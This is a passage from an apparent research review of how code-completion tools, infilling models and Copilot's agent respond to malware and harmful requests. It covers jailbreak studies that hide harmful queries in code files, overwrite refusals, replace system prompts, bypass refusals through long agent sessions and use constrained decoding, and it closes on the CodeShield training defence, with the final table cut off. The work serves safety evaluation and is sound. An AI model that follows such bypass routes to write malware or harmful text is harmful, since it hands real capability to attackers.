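MalwareBench, RedCode-Gen and *RMCBench* do not show what happens when an editor sends a model only a prefix and suffix with infilling markers. The closest evidence is Zhang and colleagues' 2026 attack test, which gave the base models their native infilling markers.

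The base version of Qwen2.5-Coder always gave a harmful answer to the simpler attacks, and the lowest rate for either base model was 95.4%. Very few of their answers could therefore have been irrelevant, whereas irrelevant answers made CodeGen-Multi appear cautious. Modern base models fill in missing code well enough that, without refusal training, they give harmful answers.

The result still does not measure how often a model will complete malware. Zhang and colleagues describe SAL, the benchmark used in the test, as a measure of resistance to injection attacks, and they report attack success without a separate figure for refusals. The inputs were also deliberate attacks, whereas most completion tasks in *RMCBench* are ordinary malicious files with a few lines removed.

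The Huawei test of DeepSeek V3.2 found a lower rate for infilling, 40.58% on the AdvBench requests, but its inputs were sentences rather than code. The two tests suggest that infilling often gets past refusal training or avoids it. Neither test gives a rate for real malicious source files. A researcher could measure one with the files in *RMCBench* by sending the same gap to one model with infilling markers and then inside a chat, and running the completed code.

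The age of the models also limits these findings. The newest models tested were Llama 3 8B (2024) in *RMCBench*, GPT-4o and Claude Opus in RedCode-Gen, and DeepSeek-R1 (early 2025) in MalwareBench. Even the 2026 infilling test used the Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-V3 families, from 2024. Young and Moody searched the literature up to May 2026, but they compiled the original results without rerunning the collections on newer models. The figures of 15.36% for completion and 7.29% for translation are for chat models from 2022 to 2024, and developers have changed their safety training considerably since then.

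## What editor assistants do with a harmful file

*RMCBench* and *RedCode* sent unfinished programs straight to a model. In an editor assistant, software also chooses and arranges the text the model reads, then checks the model's output before the developer sees it. These steps could stop a malicious completion, or remove the signs that would have led the model to refuse.

GitHub Copilot, the assistant with the fullest public description of these steps, is several products under one name. Its inline suggestions appear as the developer types, its chat panel answers questions, and its agent edits files and runs commands. A result for one product may not hold for the others, because they can use different models and send those models different text.

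### From the cursor to the suggestion

Suppose a developer writing the temperature function from earlier has stopped after `scaled = `. A second tab holds a test checking that 100 degrees Celsius gives 212 degrees Fahrenheit.

Copilot first collects context, which, according to GitHub's 2026 application card, includes the code around the cursor, the developer's recent edits and snippets from other open tabs. A test open in another tab may therefore help the model find the right formula. In *Security Attacks on LLM-based Code Completion Tools*, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) noted from GitHub's documentation of the time that Copilot also read the file's name.

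The choice of context affects whether the model could recognise a malicious program. A file's purpose may be obvious from its name, a comment at the top or another file in the project, while the twenty lines around the cursor look like ordinary networking code. According to GitHub's bug bounty rules, Copilot can hold only a very limited context and may overlook useful functions elsewhere in the same file, so it could overlook evidence of harm in the same way.

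The software then arranges the context into a prompt and adds a system prompt, where GitHub places its instruction to refuse requests that may breach its content policies. The infilling strings described earlier have no natural place for such an instruction, so Copilot's model must receive more than a prefix and a suffix. GitHub doesn't publish the format. GitHub also invites developers to steer suggestions with comments such as "use recursion", so a comment can work as an instruction. A comment that openly describes a harmful purpose might therefore steer the model towards harmful code, but it would also give the model a reason to refuse.

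The prompt goes to a language model that GitHub has fine-tuned for inline suggestions. The model can finish the line, write a new block, or propose changes and deletions elsewhere in the file. GitHub doesn't say in the card whether the model had refusal training before the fine-tuning, or how much of its effect remained afterward. The experiments on Llama 2 showed that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals.

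GitHub says that its filters detect and block harmful or offensive content and insecure code in suggestions. A separate check looks for suggestions that match public code and, depending on the user's settings, blocks them or labels them with their source. That check might occasionally stop a copy of published malware, such as the files in *RMCBench*, which all came from popular GitHub repositories. But it is meant to deal with licensing, and users can choose to let matches through.

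The editor displays a suggestion in a different style from the rest of the file and doesn't insert it until the developer accepts it. GitHub counts this human review among its safety measures. It protects developers from code they don't want, but it can't prevent harm when the developer wants the malicious code.

GitHub says that the model must produce only code edits, with no free-form text, and that the system prompt requires a refusal response. It doesn't say what a refusal looks like under that restriction. The model might return an empty edit, or a fixed phrase that the software recognises and discards. In either case the developer would see nothing, just as when a filter blocks a suggestion or the model has nothing to propose, so an outside tester couldn't tell which missing suggestions were refusals.

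### What GitHub tests and what it publishes

GitHub does adversarial testing, using inputs designed to make the model produce harmful, insecure or policy-violating output, when it updates the base model or significantly changes the sources of training data. "Base model" here seems to mean whichever model GitHub starts from, which could already have had refusal training. GitHub does not list changes to the system prompt, filters or context selection as triggers for this testing, although it says that it continues to monitor the feature's safety.

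GitHub tests a new model against the one already in use, and people review any result that has become worse. This is a sensible way to catch a decline between versions, but it does not show whether the old model was safe, because a new model that completes malware as readily as the old one would show no decline.

GitHub ran the evaluations with its safety components switched on, so its results should describe the whole product and not the model alone. A company choosing an assistant would need those results, but GitHub publishes no refusal, block or false-alarm rates. It says that its test data come from synthetic and public sources and that AI-assisted annotators score the responses, without naming the test sets or giving their size. The broad heading of harmful content may include malicious code, but GitHub doesn't say so in the card.

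GitHub tests the quality of candidate models on groups of users, measuring how often they see suggestions, how often they accept them and whether they keep using the feature. A model that withheld code would tend to score worse on all three measures. GitHub doesn't explain how it weighs lower scores against safety results, and ordinary users probably request malware too rarely to affect the averages much.

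In the card, GitHub warns that when Copilot completes the description of a pull request (a proposal to merge changes into a project), it may repeat harmful or offensive terms from the existing material. GitHub gives no similar warning about code, although inline suggestions also follow the surrounding text closely.

### Harmful text from completion tools

Cheng and colleagues tested the coding assistants Copilot and Amazon Q in a paper that later appeared at AAAI 2025. They used GPT-4 to write 80 queries that violated OpenAI's usage policy, 20 each on illegal content, hate speech, pornography and other harmful content. They placed the queries in code files in several ways and used a script to trigger completions. GPT-4 then judged whether each completion broke the policy. They also sent adapted versions of the files to three OpenAI chat models.

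The table gives the percentage of queries that ended in a harmful answer, averaged over five trials in the main tests. The files were in Python, except in the Go column.

| System | Simpler method | More complex method | Simpler method, in Go | Simpler method, one element removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 99.4 | 41.3 | 98.8 | 7.5 |
| Amazon Q | 46.3 | 22.3 | 71.3 | 5.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 68.3 | 33.8 | not given | not given |
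| GPT-4 | 23.8 | 16.3 | not given | not given |
| GPT-4o | 36.5 | 41.3 | not given | not given |

The 99.4% figure is for harmful text. The queries asked for material that a chat model should decline to write in prose, and the tools supplied it inside a code file. The study shows that Copilot's safeguards in 2024 did little to keep such text out of its suggestions, but it doesn't measure how often Copilot would have completed malicious code such as a keylogger.

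The last column gives the rates after Cheng and colleagues removed one element from their files. The tools then mostly returned ordinary code, and the rates fell to 7.5% and 5.0%, or about six and four of the 80 queries. They concluded that this element had shifted the tools from completing code to something closer to answering questions in a chat. The high rates thus came from completion tools behaving like chat models without a chat model's refusals. A file that only contained a harmful phrase usually led to more code and seldom to harmful text.

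This drop doesn't show that the tools were cautious. A tool that returns ordinary code hasn't refused, and it may have missed the harmful meaning altogether, as CodeGen-Multi seemed to do with requests for malware. The distinction matters even more for malicious code, where continuing with code is what does the harm. Cheng and colleagues' experiment doesn't test that case.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that completion tools are far more vulnerable than general chat models. Their figures support this for Copilot but not for Amazon Q, which gave harmful answers less often than GPT-3.5 with both methods. The products also used different models. Cheng and colleagues list Copilot's as a fine-tuned version of Codex, OpenAI's early code model, and Amazon did not disclose its own. Copilot's high rate may come more from an older model with little refusal training than from the editor. The later attack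 test by Zhang and colleagues is consistent with this, since base models gave harmful answers far more often than chat models did, though the chat models used a different format.

Some tools did show signs of safeguards. Amazon Q had a notably lower rate on the pornography queries and often stopped partway through a completion, which suggests that a filter was checking its output. The researchers also found a rule in Copilot that blocked text containing the characters of an email address. The rule was weak, since in a separate test of memorised training data Copilot produced 54 email addresses that exactly matched those of real GitHub users. Cheng and colleagues infer that the tools relied mainly on lists of sensitive words, because suggestions must appear too quickly for slower checks.

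Amazon Q's rate rose by 25 points when the files were in Go. *RMCBench* similarly found fewer refusals in Go than in Python. The two studies used different systems and different kinds of harm, so the agreement may be a coincidence, but both results are consistent with safety training that covers common programming languages better than less common ones.

Two security companies have published individual cases. Nelson's *New Jailbreaks Allow Users to Manipulate GitHub Copilot* describes one found by researchers at Apex. They wrote a request for a keylogger into a code file as if to an assistant, and Copilot's first inline suggestion was a sentence declining it. Infilling models get almost no training in refusing requests, so the refusal probably came from a model with some chat training. The request was also formatted as part of a conversation, which made base models refuse more often too.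 After the researchers changed the file, Copilot went on to help. Unlike in a chat service, where the provider keeps the record of what the assistant said, a developer using an editor can rewrite everything in the file, including a refusal.

Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found something similar in an assistant that it didn't name. The assistant refused when a researcher asked in the chat panel for instructions for making an improvised weapon, but its auto-completion feature supplied them when the researcher put the same request in a file. The auto-completion also refused in another file that was arranged slightly differently. Unit 42 attributes the difference to how the file began the answer, which fits the dependence on opening words described earlier.

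The demonstration consists of screenshots without counts, so it can't show how often the auto-completion would comply. The file that led to a refusal also asked about a different weapon from the file that led to compliance, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled. As in Cheng and colleagues' study, the output was harmful text, not code. But the case shows that one product's chat panel and auto-completion could treat the same request differently, and that the auto-completion could refuse.

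Both companies also called the underlying models outside the normal editor. Unit 42 replaced an assistant's system prompt with its own, and Apex's researchers said they could alter Copilot's. Because GitHub places its mandated refusal in the system prompt, that safeguard works only for requests that pass through GitHub's software unchanged. Refusal training or a filter on GitHub's servers would not have this weakness.

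### The same requests in four settings

In *Refused in Chat, Written in Code*, Kumar and Maple (2026) of the Alan Turing Institute tested newer models with a more careful design. They studied Copilot's agent, not its inline suggestions. They chose 204 harmful requests from three public collections. Seventy-eight were programming tasks from Hammurabi's Code, which covers malware, copyright misuse and other harmful software. The other 126 were general harmful requests, 75 from HarmBench and 51 from AdvBench.

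Each request went to four models through Copilot in Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, between 2 April and 22 June 2026. The researchers left all settings at their defaults and presented the requests in four ways:

- as a plain message in the chat panel;
- in a data file that the model had to read and answer;
- as a single code edit, in which the model had to add the harmful answer to existing code;
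- in the course of a longer development session, with several exchanges between the user and the agent.

The user's messages followed a fixed script, and the researchers never supplied any part of a harmful answer. They counted an answer as harmful only if it was specific and usable and fulfilled the request. The table gives the number of harmful answers out of 204.

| Model | Plain chat | Request in a data file | Single code edit | Long session |
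|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 204 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 204 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2 | 2 | 2 | 204 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 | 4 | 4 | 204 |
| Total, out of 816 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 816 |

In the three simple settings, each model gave the same number of harmful answers whether the request arrived as a message, in a file or as an edit to a program. Each setting produced eight harmful answers, all to the programming tasks. The rate was 2.6% on those tasks and zero on the 504 other pairs of model and request. Models sometimes refused the code edit by saying that they could not modify the code to produce harmful responses.

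This is strong evidence against the idea that putting a request into code is enough to stop a model from refusing it. The low refusal rates in *RMCBench* and the *SpecCloak* study had suggested it might be. Kumar and Maple tested newer commercial models, whose developers may have extended safety training to requests that involve code. The requests also kept their original blunt wording in all three settings. Blunt wording sharply raised refusals in *RMCBench*, so some of the refusals here may come from the wording and not from any understanding of the code.

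The single code edit also differs from a half-written malicious file because it contained an explicit harmful request for the model to answer. An unfinished program may not state its purpose, and an inline suggestion may come from a much smaller model that has no chat reply in which to decline. The result therefore applies to four chat-trained models that received an explicit request, and it does not show what the same models would do with the files from *RMCBench*.

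In the long session, every model gave a harmful answer to every request. The answers appeared in the project's files, not in the agent's chat replies, and the first came after about six exchanges. Kumar and Maple argue that once a request is part of a larger job, declining it resembles leaving the job unfinished. This is plausible, since developers train coding agents to complete tasks, and standard refusal training pairs a single harmful request with a reply that declines it.

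Their design can't confirm that explanation, because the long session differed from the simple settings in its length, the user's stated purpose, the harmless steps that came first and the place where the answer appeared, all at the same time. The researchers showed that neither a data file nor a single edit was enough on its own to cause the result, but they didn't remove parts of the session one at a time or look for the shortest session that would produce it.

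The total of 816 also overstates the number of independent tests. Kumar and Maple started a fresh session for each combination of model and setting, and within the long sessions they handled the requests in small batches. Once a model had written one batch of harmful answers, those answers were in its context for the next batch. The perfect score may therefore reflect as few as four sessions, in each of which the model began complying and did not stop. That would still be a serious failure, but it would be weaker evidence of how reliably a new session would produce the same outcome.

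Two experts separately judged all 816 answers without knowing which model had written them, and they agreed on every one. None of the answers was a refusal, so their agreement doesn't show how well they would have separated failures from successes. The experts judged by reading, and Kumar and Maple report no attempt to run the code. For malicious programs, the study therefore shows that the models wrote answers that looked usable to experts, but not that the programs worked. According to The Next Web's *Researchers broke GitHub Copilot’s safety by hiding harm in a workflow*, the examples that journalists at The Register saw were about cheating a breathalyser and smuggling cash.

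Other research supports the general pattern. Kumar and Maple cite JAWS-Bench, a 2025 test in which coding agents became more vulnerable as they moved from a bare prompt to a full workspace, and a 2024 study in which models refused harmful requests in chat but carried them out as agents operating a web browser. All nine models in RedCode-Gen also refused less often as agents. Kumar and Maple add a comparison inside a commercial product, with the same models and requests throughout.

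A 2026 report on another model shows that a change of wording can still matter. Willison (2026) relays security specialist Kate Moussouris's account of a test with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Researchers gave the model code containing known or deliberately planted flaws and asked it to review the code for security problems, which it refused to do. They then asked it to fix the code, and turned the results into scripts for testing the repairs. Fixing flaws is ordinary defensive work, so we can learn little about malware from this case. But this model's refusal seems to have depended more on how the task was described than on the code. By contrast, each of Kumar and Maple's four models gave the same small number of harmful answers in all three simple settings and complied fully only in the long session.

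### Where a harmful suggestion can be reported

GitHub's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting security flaws, does not cover the failures described here. Its rules exclude inline suggestions and the Copilot Chat extension in Visual Studio Code because Microsoft, GitHub's parent company, owns and maintains both. They also exclude the security of suggested code in general and chats unrelated to programming. GitHub accepts emailed reports of vulnerable patterns in suggestions but does not pay for them. The bounty covers some other Copilot products, including the agent that works on GitHub's servers, but a report must demonstrate a concrete security effect, such as access to another customer's data, rather than only show that someone influenced the output.

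GitHub refers researchers to Microsoft, which runs two related bounty programs. The *Copilot Bounty Program*, which pays $250 to $30,000, covers Microsoft's general-purpose Copilot assistants on the web, in Windows and in messaging apps, but not GitHub Copilot. The *Open Source Bounty Program* covers Visual Studio Code, but its awards are for technical flaws such as code injection and faulty access control, and it has no category for harmful output.

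Microsoft classifies harmful output separately from security vulnerabilities. Its list of content-related issues includes a category for malicious uses, which covers output that significantly reduces the effort or expertise needed for harmful activity, particularly where the information or tools are not widely available. Microsoft decides whether such an issue is in scope for investigation but does not rate its severity. The Copilot bounty requires a severity rating of at least moderate, and also lists content-related issues among those that typically earn no award. Researchers can still report them under "AI derived harm".

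A malicious completion could fit Microsoft's definition if the model wrote most of a working program. Many of the completions in *RMCBench* probably would not, because the files were already public and only a few lines were missing. The definition is a reasonable way to rank individual reports by danger, but it gives nobody a financial incentive to find out how often the inline feature completes malware. GitHub publishes no figure.

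The companies' public responses have been brief. GitHub told Apex that the harmful completions were "off-topic chat responses" and not a vulnerability, and treated the altered system prompt as an abuse issue. According to Nelson, GitHub also said it was continuing to improve its measures against harmful output. The "off-topic" label fits harmful prose better than it fits a keylogger, which is a program and so hardly off-topic for a coding assistant. The label also matches the bounty rules, which make off-topic chats ineligible.

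Kumar and Maple disclosed their findings to the affected companies. The Next Web says the researchers contacted Anthropic, Google and GitHub for comment, but reports no reply. Neither account mentions a fix. Cheng and colleagues' ethics statement doesn't mention notifying GitHub or Amazon. Their figures are for 2024 versions of the two products, so current rates could be much lower or about the same.

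Exact replication would be difficult. Kumar and Maple withheld their prompts and the harmful outputs to prevent misuse, and they warn that hosted models, filters and hidden system prompts can change without notice. They recorded the versions of the editor and the Copilot extension, but an outsider can't restore the models and filters that ran on the companies' servers. Unit 42 came closest to independently confirming the auto-completion problem when its researchers found in another assistant a weakness that others had already identified in Copilot. The long-session result has not yet been independently confirmed. Kumar and Maple propose repeating their comparison in other editors, such as Cursor and Windsurf, and with other developers' models, which would help show whether the failure comes from the models, Copilot's software or a combination of the two.

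## How far the measurements isolate the interface

If refusal depends on the chat format, a model that declines a task in a conversation should comply when given the same task outside one. Testing this means keeping the model and the task fixed and changing only the format. The table groups the main studies by the contrast they come closest to testing.

| Study | Contrast | Material | What else changed |
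|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | A | Attacks on completion tools | The output format |
| Jiang and colleagues | B | General harmful requests | Almost nothing |
| Budathoki and colleagues | B | General harmful requests | Almost nothing |
| Li and colleagues (Huawei) | Close to B | General harmful requests | The template stayed, but added text began the model's answer |
| *RMCBench* | C | Malware requests and malicious files | The tasks, the wording and the amount of code to write |
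| Chen and colleagues | C | Malware requests and engineering documents | Length, role and technical detail |
| Kumar and Maple | C | Blunt harmful requests in an editor's agent | Little in the simple settings, almost everything in the long session |
| Guo and colleagues | C, one side only | Functions to complete | No plain request for comparison |
| Cheng and colleagues | Unclear | Harmful text in code files | The model and the software around it |

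The clean tests of contrast B used sentences, and the tests that used malicious files kept the conversation format. Zhang and colleagues prompted models with native infilling markers, but they compared base models with chat models. None of these studies gave a chat-trained model the same malicious file with and without its chat template, the comparison that matters most for an editor.

### What the chat markers account for

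Contrast B best supports the claim. The chat models that Jiang and colleagues tested, from 2023 and 2024, all gave more harmful answers without their markers. Budathoki and colleagues found the same in three small instruction-tuned models, in a robustness check that removed the template their main experiment had kept in every test. The table gives the percentage of requests from two general collections, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, that ended in a harmful answer.

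| Model | HarmBench, with template | HarmBench, without | SORRY-Bench, with template | SORRY-Bench, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12.18 | 35.44 | 26.72 | 35.15 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 11.56 | 17.75 | 16.04 | 19.92 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 17.69 | 33.94 | 36.29 | 44.92 |

Harmful answers were 4 to 23 percentage points more common without the template in every column, so the template does protect these models. Even without it, more than half the requests in each column got no harmful answer. Some of those responses may have been rambling rather than refusals, because the check counted only harmful answers.

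The effect of removing the markers also depends on which ones are removed and on the model. Removing only the user and assistant labels raised Qwen's rate on HarmBench to 48.75%, but sending the bare request with no markers gave 32.13%. Gemma's rate for the bare request was 14.50%, barely above its rate with the full template.

A chat template isn't enough to produce refusals either. Chen and colleagues tested five models with their chat templates, and the models still refused almost none of the engineering documents. The template's markers therefore seem to make refusal more likely by an amount that varies by model, and other features of the task can outweigh them.

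### Other explanations for the gap

Missing risk words explain much of the drop in refusals. In *RMCBench*, about seven tenths of the drop between openly malicious requests and file completion came from removing the malicious keywords, before any file was involved. CIRCLE, a 2025 collection of prompts that ask a model to run code that exhausts a computer's resources, uses both openly malicious and plausibly harmless wording. Young and Moody's review reports that the harmless wording substantially weakened refusal in the seven commercial models tested.

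Wording alone can't explain the results, because Chen and colleagues' models also accepted documents that kept the risk words. Kumar and Maple found that newer models still refused bluntly worded requests placed in a data file or a code edit. These results suggest that a blunt request is still recognisable as a request when it is inside a file, but a long technical document isn't always.

Harmful code already in the input could also lower refusals, perhaps because continuing it looks like routine editing. The low refusal rate for translation in *RMCBench* fits this explanation, but those tasks also lack a description, which could explain the low rate instead.

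JAWS-Bench varied the amount of code given to coding agents. Young and Moody report that the agents accepted 61% of attacks given as prompts in an empty workspace. Mean attack success was about 71% when the workspace held one partly written malicious file and 75% when it held a project of several files. The rise is modest, and acceptance may not measure the same thing as attack success. The tasks also differed, since the prompts came from *RMCBench* while the JAWS-Bench researchers prepared the files. A better test would give a model the same task several times, with more of the program already written each time.

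The age of the models is another possible explanation, because the main completion benchmarks used models from 2024 or earlier. Li and colleagues at Huawei compared 32 open models released between September 2023 and December 2025, ranking them by their worst average result under several attacks. Newer Qwen, GLM and Mistral models were generally safer than their predecessors. But GLM-4.5-Air, Seed-OSS-36B and openPangu-Embedded-7B, all from the second half of 2025, did worse than Llama 3.1 8B from July 2024, so a release date is a poor guide to safety training. The tests also used general harmful requests, so they can't show whether newer models refuse unfinished malware more often.

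A weak model may fail to refuse a malicious request because it doesn't recognise the harm, and then fail to write anything harmful because it can't program well enough. Such a model will look dangerous in a study that reports only refusals and safe in one that reports only working malware.

A lack of refusal training is the simplest explanation for contrast A and for what happens in an editor that uses a base model. It can't explain the gap in *RMCBench*, where the same instruction-tuned models did both kinds of task, or the effect of removing the chat template from an instruction-tuned model.

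### When a model neither refuses nor does harm

Chen and colleagues also tested whether the malware worked when models failed to refuse. They used an automated attack to give eight models the 160 malware tasks in RedCode-Gen, then ran the resulting programs in an isolated sandbox. A program counted as harmful only if it ran to completion and showed the behaviour expected of its type of malware. Ransomware, for example, had to read the user's files and write encrypted copies.

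| Outcome | Attempts | Share of 1,280 |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 132 | 10.31% |
| Execution-verified harm | 370 | 28.91% |
| Neither | 778 | 60.78% |

In the eight-model test, the attack succeeded almost 90% of the time when judged by refusals and 29% of the time when judged by working malware. The two rates are comparable because they come from the same attempts. The near-zero refusal rates in the same paper come from a separate experiment on five other models, so they aren't directly comparable with either figure.

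Results also varied widely between the eight models. Qwen3-Coder-Plus wrote verified malware for 83 of the 160 tasks and Kimi2.7-Code for 17. GPT-5.6-terra, one of the newest, refused only one task but produced verified malware for 27. Its other answers might have left out the harmful parts, contained bugs or failed because of the sandbox. The published counts don't separate these possibilities.

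Some developers now train models to answer requests while leaving out the harmful parts. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, OpenAI reports that a GPT-5 model trained this way was safer than the earlier o3 by 9 percentage points on requests with both harmless and harmful uses, and by 10 on malicious ones. It also gave more helpful answers to malicious requests when its output was safe. A study that counts every non-refusal as compliance would count these safe answers as failures.

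Judges that read the code but don't run it can make a similar mistake. In Chen and colleagues' study, a judge-based test counted 107 of 160 attempts on OpenAI's o4-mini as successful, but execution confirmed only 53. The model refused 46 of the attempts. If both counts describe the same answers, the judge accepted nearly all of the other 114.

However, the sandbox probably misses some harm. Programs had 20 seconds to run and no outside network access, so malware that waits before acting or depends on a remote server could fail the test and still work elsewhere. A skilled user could also repair a broken program. The 28.91% figure is better read as the share of attempts that produced working malware without further help.

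### How much the missing lines add

Running a completed file shows whether the whole program works, but not how much of it the model wrote. The model's share ranges from a few lines in the malicious files from *RMCBench* to nearly all the code in RedCode-Gen.

The number of missing lines is only a rough guide to how much the model contributes. Four lines might only close some brackets, or they might make an encryption routine work when the user couldn't have written them. The model's contribution also depends on whether the user could find the missing code elsewhere.

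In JAWS-Bench's multi-file projects, the researchers removed the body of one function, and the agents had to fill it in. Young and Moody report that 32% of the outputs were attack code ready to deploy, while in the empty workspace 27% ran from start to finish. Each figure is a little under half the share of attacks that had succeeded or been accepted in the same setting. This is some evidence that having most of a project already written didn't greatly improve the chance of getting a working result, perhaps because one new function has to fit several existing files. But the two settings used different tasks, and the measures may not match exactly.

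A better measure would compare the model's completion with simpler ways of filling the gap. Researchers could run each file with an empty function in the gap, with code from a small model that anyone can download, and with the tested model's code. The tested model adds something only if its version does harm that the other two don't. A model that completes hundreds of malicious files might still add little by this measure, though its failure to refuse would still be a concern for tasks where more of the code is missing.

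### Whether judges agree

The rates in these studies also depend on how refusals are labelled. None of the thirteen collections in the 2026 review by Young and Moody reports chance-corrected agreement between independent judges on refusal labels. Some collections use their authors' own labels, while others use automatic classifiers, records of what the code did, or the source of the original malware. JailbreakBench provides 300 human judgements for checking its automatic judge, but no chance-corrected agreement score.

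Fleiss' kappa is a standard score of this kind. Suppose n judges label an answer, a of them calling it a refusal and b calling it something else. The share of pairs of judges that agree is

P = (a² + b² − n) / (n(n − 1)).

With five judges, P is 1 when all agree, 0.6 when they split four to one, and 0.4 when they split three to two. Averaging P over all the answers gives the observed agreement, P̄. The agreement expected by chance, Pₑ, is the square of the overall share of refusal votes plus the square of the share of other votes. Kappa is then

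κ = (P̄ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The next table uses invented votes from five judges on two sets of four answers.

| Invented set | Refusal votes on each answer | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed answers | 5, 4, 1, 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Almost no refusals | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.80 | 0.82 | −0.11 |

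The judges agree equally often in both sets, but kappa drops sharply when nearly all the labels are the same. Chance agreement is then so high that even a few disagreements bring kappa to zero or below.

*Code as a Weapon* (Young and Moody, 2026) used five language models to label 6,675 prompts as asking for code or for knowledge. Overall, kappa was 0.767, which researchers usually describe as substantial agreement. On the 160 prompts from RedCode, all five models agreed on 100 and split four to one on the other 60. Observed agreement was 0.85, but kappa was −0.081. Kappa can be this low despite high agreement when almost all the labels fall in one category, so Young and Moody recommend also reporting observed agreement in such cases.

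Those judges labelled the prompts, not the models' answers, so their agreement doesn't show that refusal labels are reliable. The sharp drop in kappa still matters for completion studies, where refusals can be so rare that a low kappa reveals little about the judges' reliability. A study would need to report both kappa and raw agreement, and ideally also how often the judges agree on answers that at least one of them considers a refusal.

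Judges can also agree and still be wrong. The automatic judge in *RMCBench* labelled most of the unclear answers in a checked sample as harmful, and several judges with the same tendency would agree with one another. Li and colleagues reduced random variation by taking a majority vote over nine runs of the same safety classifier, but all nine runs can repeat a systematic mistake. For this reason, Young and Moody recommend in their review that automatic labels be checked against human ones.

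An automatic judge may also be unable to label the most harmful material. In *Code as a Weapon*, the content policy of the service hosting one of the five judges blocked 123 prompts, 115 of them from AdvBench. The other four judges were enough to settle those labels, but if a study relied on a single blocked judge, the cases it lost would mostly be the most openly harmful ones.

Refusal rates from different collections wouldn't be comparable even with better judges. Young and Moody point out that a model refusing 80% of the prompts in both the MalwareBench and CySecBench collections isn't necessarily refusing the same kind of thing. MalwareBench consists of handwritten requests and disguised versions of them, while language models generated the CySecBench prompts. The collections also divide malware into different categories. Only *RMCBench* makes the completion or translation of existing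 code a main part of its design, though RedCode and JAWS-Bench include related tasks.

Using the same judge throughout a study solves part of the problem, but only if the judge makes similar mistakes in each format. Phrase lists don't make similar mistakes across formats, and neither does a judge told to count any completion as harmful, as in *RMCBench*. Humans therefore need to check the judge's labels separately for each format.

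### An experiment that could separate the causes

A researcher could separate most of these explanations by giving each task in four formats to a single instruction-tuned checkpoint, meaning one fixed version of a model. The checkpoint would have to refuse most plain requests for malware and still be able to fill gaps in code.

| Format | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Chat request | A message describing the missing function |
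| File inside a chat | A message containing the unfinished file and an instruction to complete it |
| Raw continuation | The file up to the gap, with no chat markers |
| Infilling | The code before and after the gap, with infilling markers |

All four versions would have to describe the program's purpose equally openly. Comparing the chat request with the file inside a chat tests contrast C. Comparing the file inside a chat with raw continuation comes close to contrast B, but raw continuation also lacks the instruction and any code after the gap, so the researcher would need to send the complete chat message without its markers as a further control. Comparing raw continuation with infilling shows the combined effect of the code after the gap and the infilling markers. Testing the base model in the same formats would add contrast A.

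Each malicious file also needs a harmless partner of similar length and structure, such as a backup program to match ransomware. Some existing benchmarks include similar controls: JailbreakBench pairs its 100 harmful behaviours with 100 harmless ones, and CyberSecEval 2 measures how often models refuse harmless security requests. Here, the harmless files would also show whether the model can still program in each format. If it fails on half of them in raw continuation, a drop in working malware there could occur because the model handles the format poorly rather than because it avoids writing malware.

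The researcher would record refusals, broken code, working but harmless code, and harm confirmed by running the code as separate outcomes. An empty gap or an explanatory comment would count as a possible refusal. The researcher would also run the unfinished file in the sandbox with a placeholder, to show what the model added. Judges would label a sample from every format, including the harmless files.

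The number of tasks matters because a small study can easily miss a real difference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model receives 200 tasks both as chat requests and as files inside a chat. It refuses 70 tasks in both formats, 50 only as requests, 10 only as files, and 70 in neither. It therefore refuses 60% of requests and 40% of files, a difference of 20 percentage points. Because each task appears in both formats, the standard error depends on the tasks where the two results differ:

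√(50 + 10 − (50 − 10)² / 200) / 200 ≈ 0.036.

The 95% confidence interval is 20 ± 1.96 × 3.6 points, or roughly 13 to 27. If two unrelated sets of 200 tasks had given the same rates, the interval would be about 10 to 30. Matching the tasks therefore makes the result more precise as well as fairer.

Rates of working malware are harder to compare between formats because working malware is less common. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the true rate of execution-verified harm was 10% in one format and 15% in another. With separate sets of tasks, a study would need about 680 tasks per format to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. *RMCBench* has 100 completion tasks. Using the same tasks in both formats would reduce the number needed, but several gaps cut from one malicious file would add less information than the same number of gaps cut from separate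 files.

Researchers could run this experiment on open models, since they control the exact text those models receive. Only the provider could run it on a hosted editor such as Copilot, because outsiders can't remove the instructions the software adds or choose which model answers.

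## Safeguards that do not depend on a chat refusal

A code editor can't rely on a chat refusal. Its maker can instead train the model to stay safe while writing code, check the text that goes into and out of the model, or limit how customers may call it. All three safeguards become weaker once users have their own copy of the model.

### Training for safe output in code

Some services let a caller require every answer to be valid code in a given language. Developers use this option to prevent syntax errors, but it also leaves the model no way to refuse in words. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code* (2026) proposes a defence called CodeShield, which uses harmless code as the safe output in safety training. Infilling models also cannot usefully refuse in words, because the editor treats whatever they write as part of the file.

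The researchers took 744 requests for malicious code from a public safety dataset and used a language model to expand them to 2,000. For each request they collected a refusal in words, a harmful program written by the model they were training, and five harmless programs unrelated to the request. They then used direct preference optimisation. For a request x, a preferred answer a and a rejected answer b, the standard loss is

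−log σ( β [ log (p(a | x) / p₀(a | x)) − log (p(b | x) / p₀(b | x)) ] ),

where p₀ is the model before this training, p is the model in training, β is a constant and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). With β set to 1, the loss starts at 0.69 and falls to 0.22 once training has doubled the probability of a and halved that of b. CodeShield ranks the refusal above any code, and the unrelated harmless code above the harmful program. The model should therefore refuse when it can use words and write something harmless when it can't. To preserve its general ability, the researchers also trained it on 40,000 ordinary programming tasks.

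The tests covered three open models, with 182 requests from RMCBench and 320 from MalwareBench. For comparison, the same models were trained on the same requests with refusals in words as the only preferred answers. The table gives the average percentage of requests that ended in a harmful answer.

| Model | Words allowed, before | Words allowed, CodeShield | Code only, before | Code only, ordinary refusal training | Code only, CodeShield |
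|---|---|---|---|---|---|
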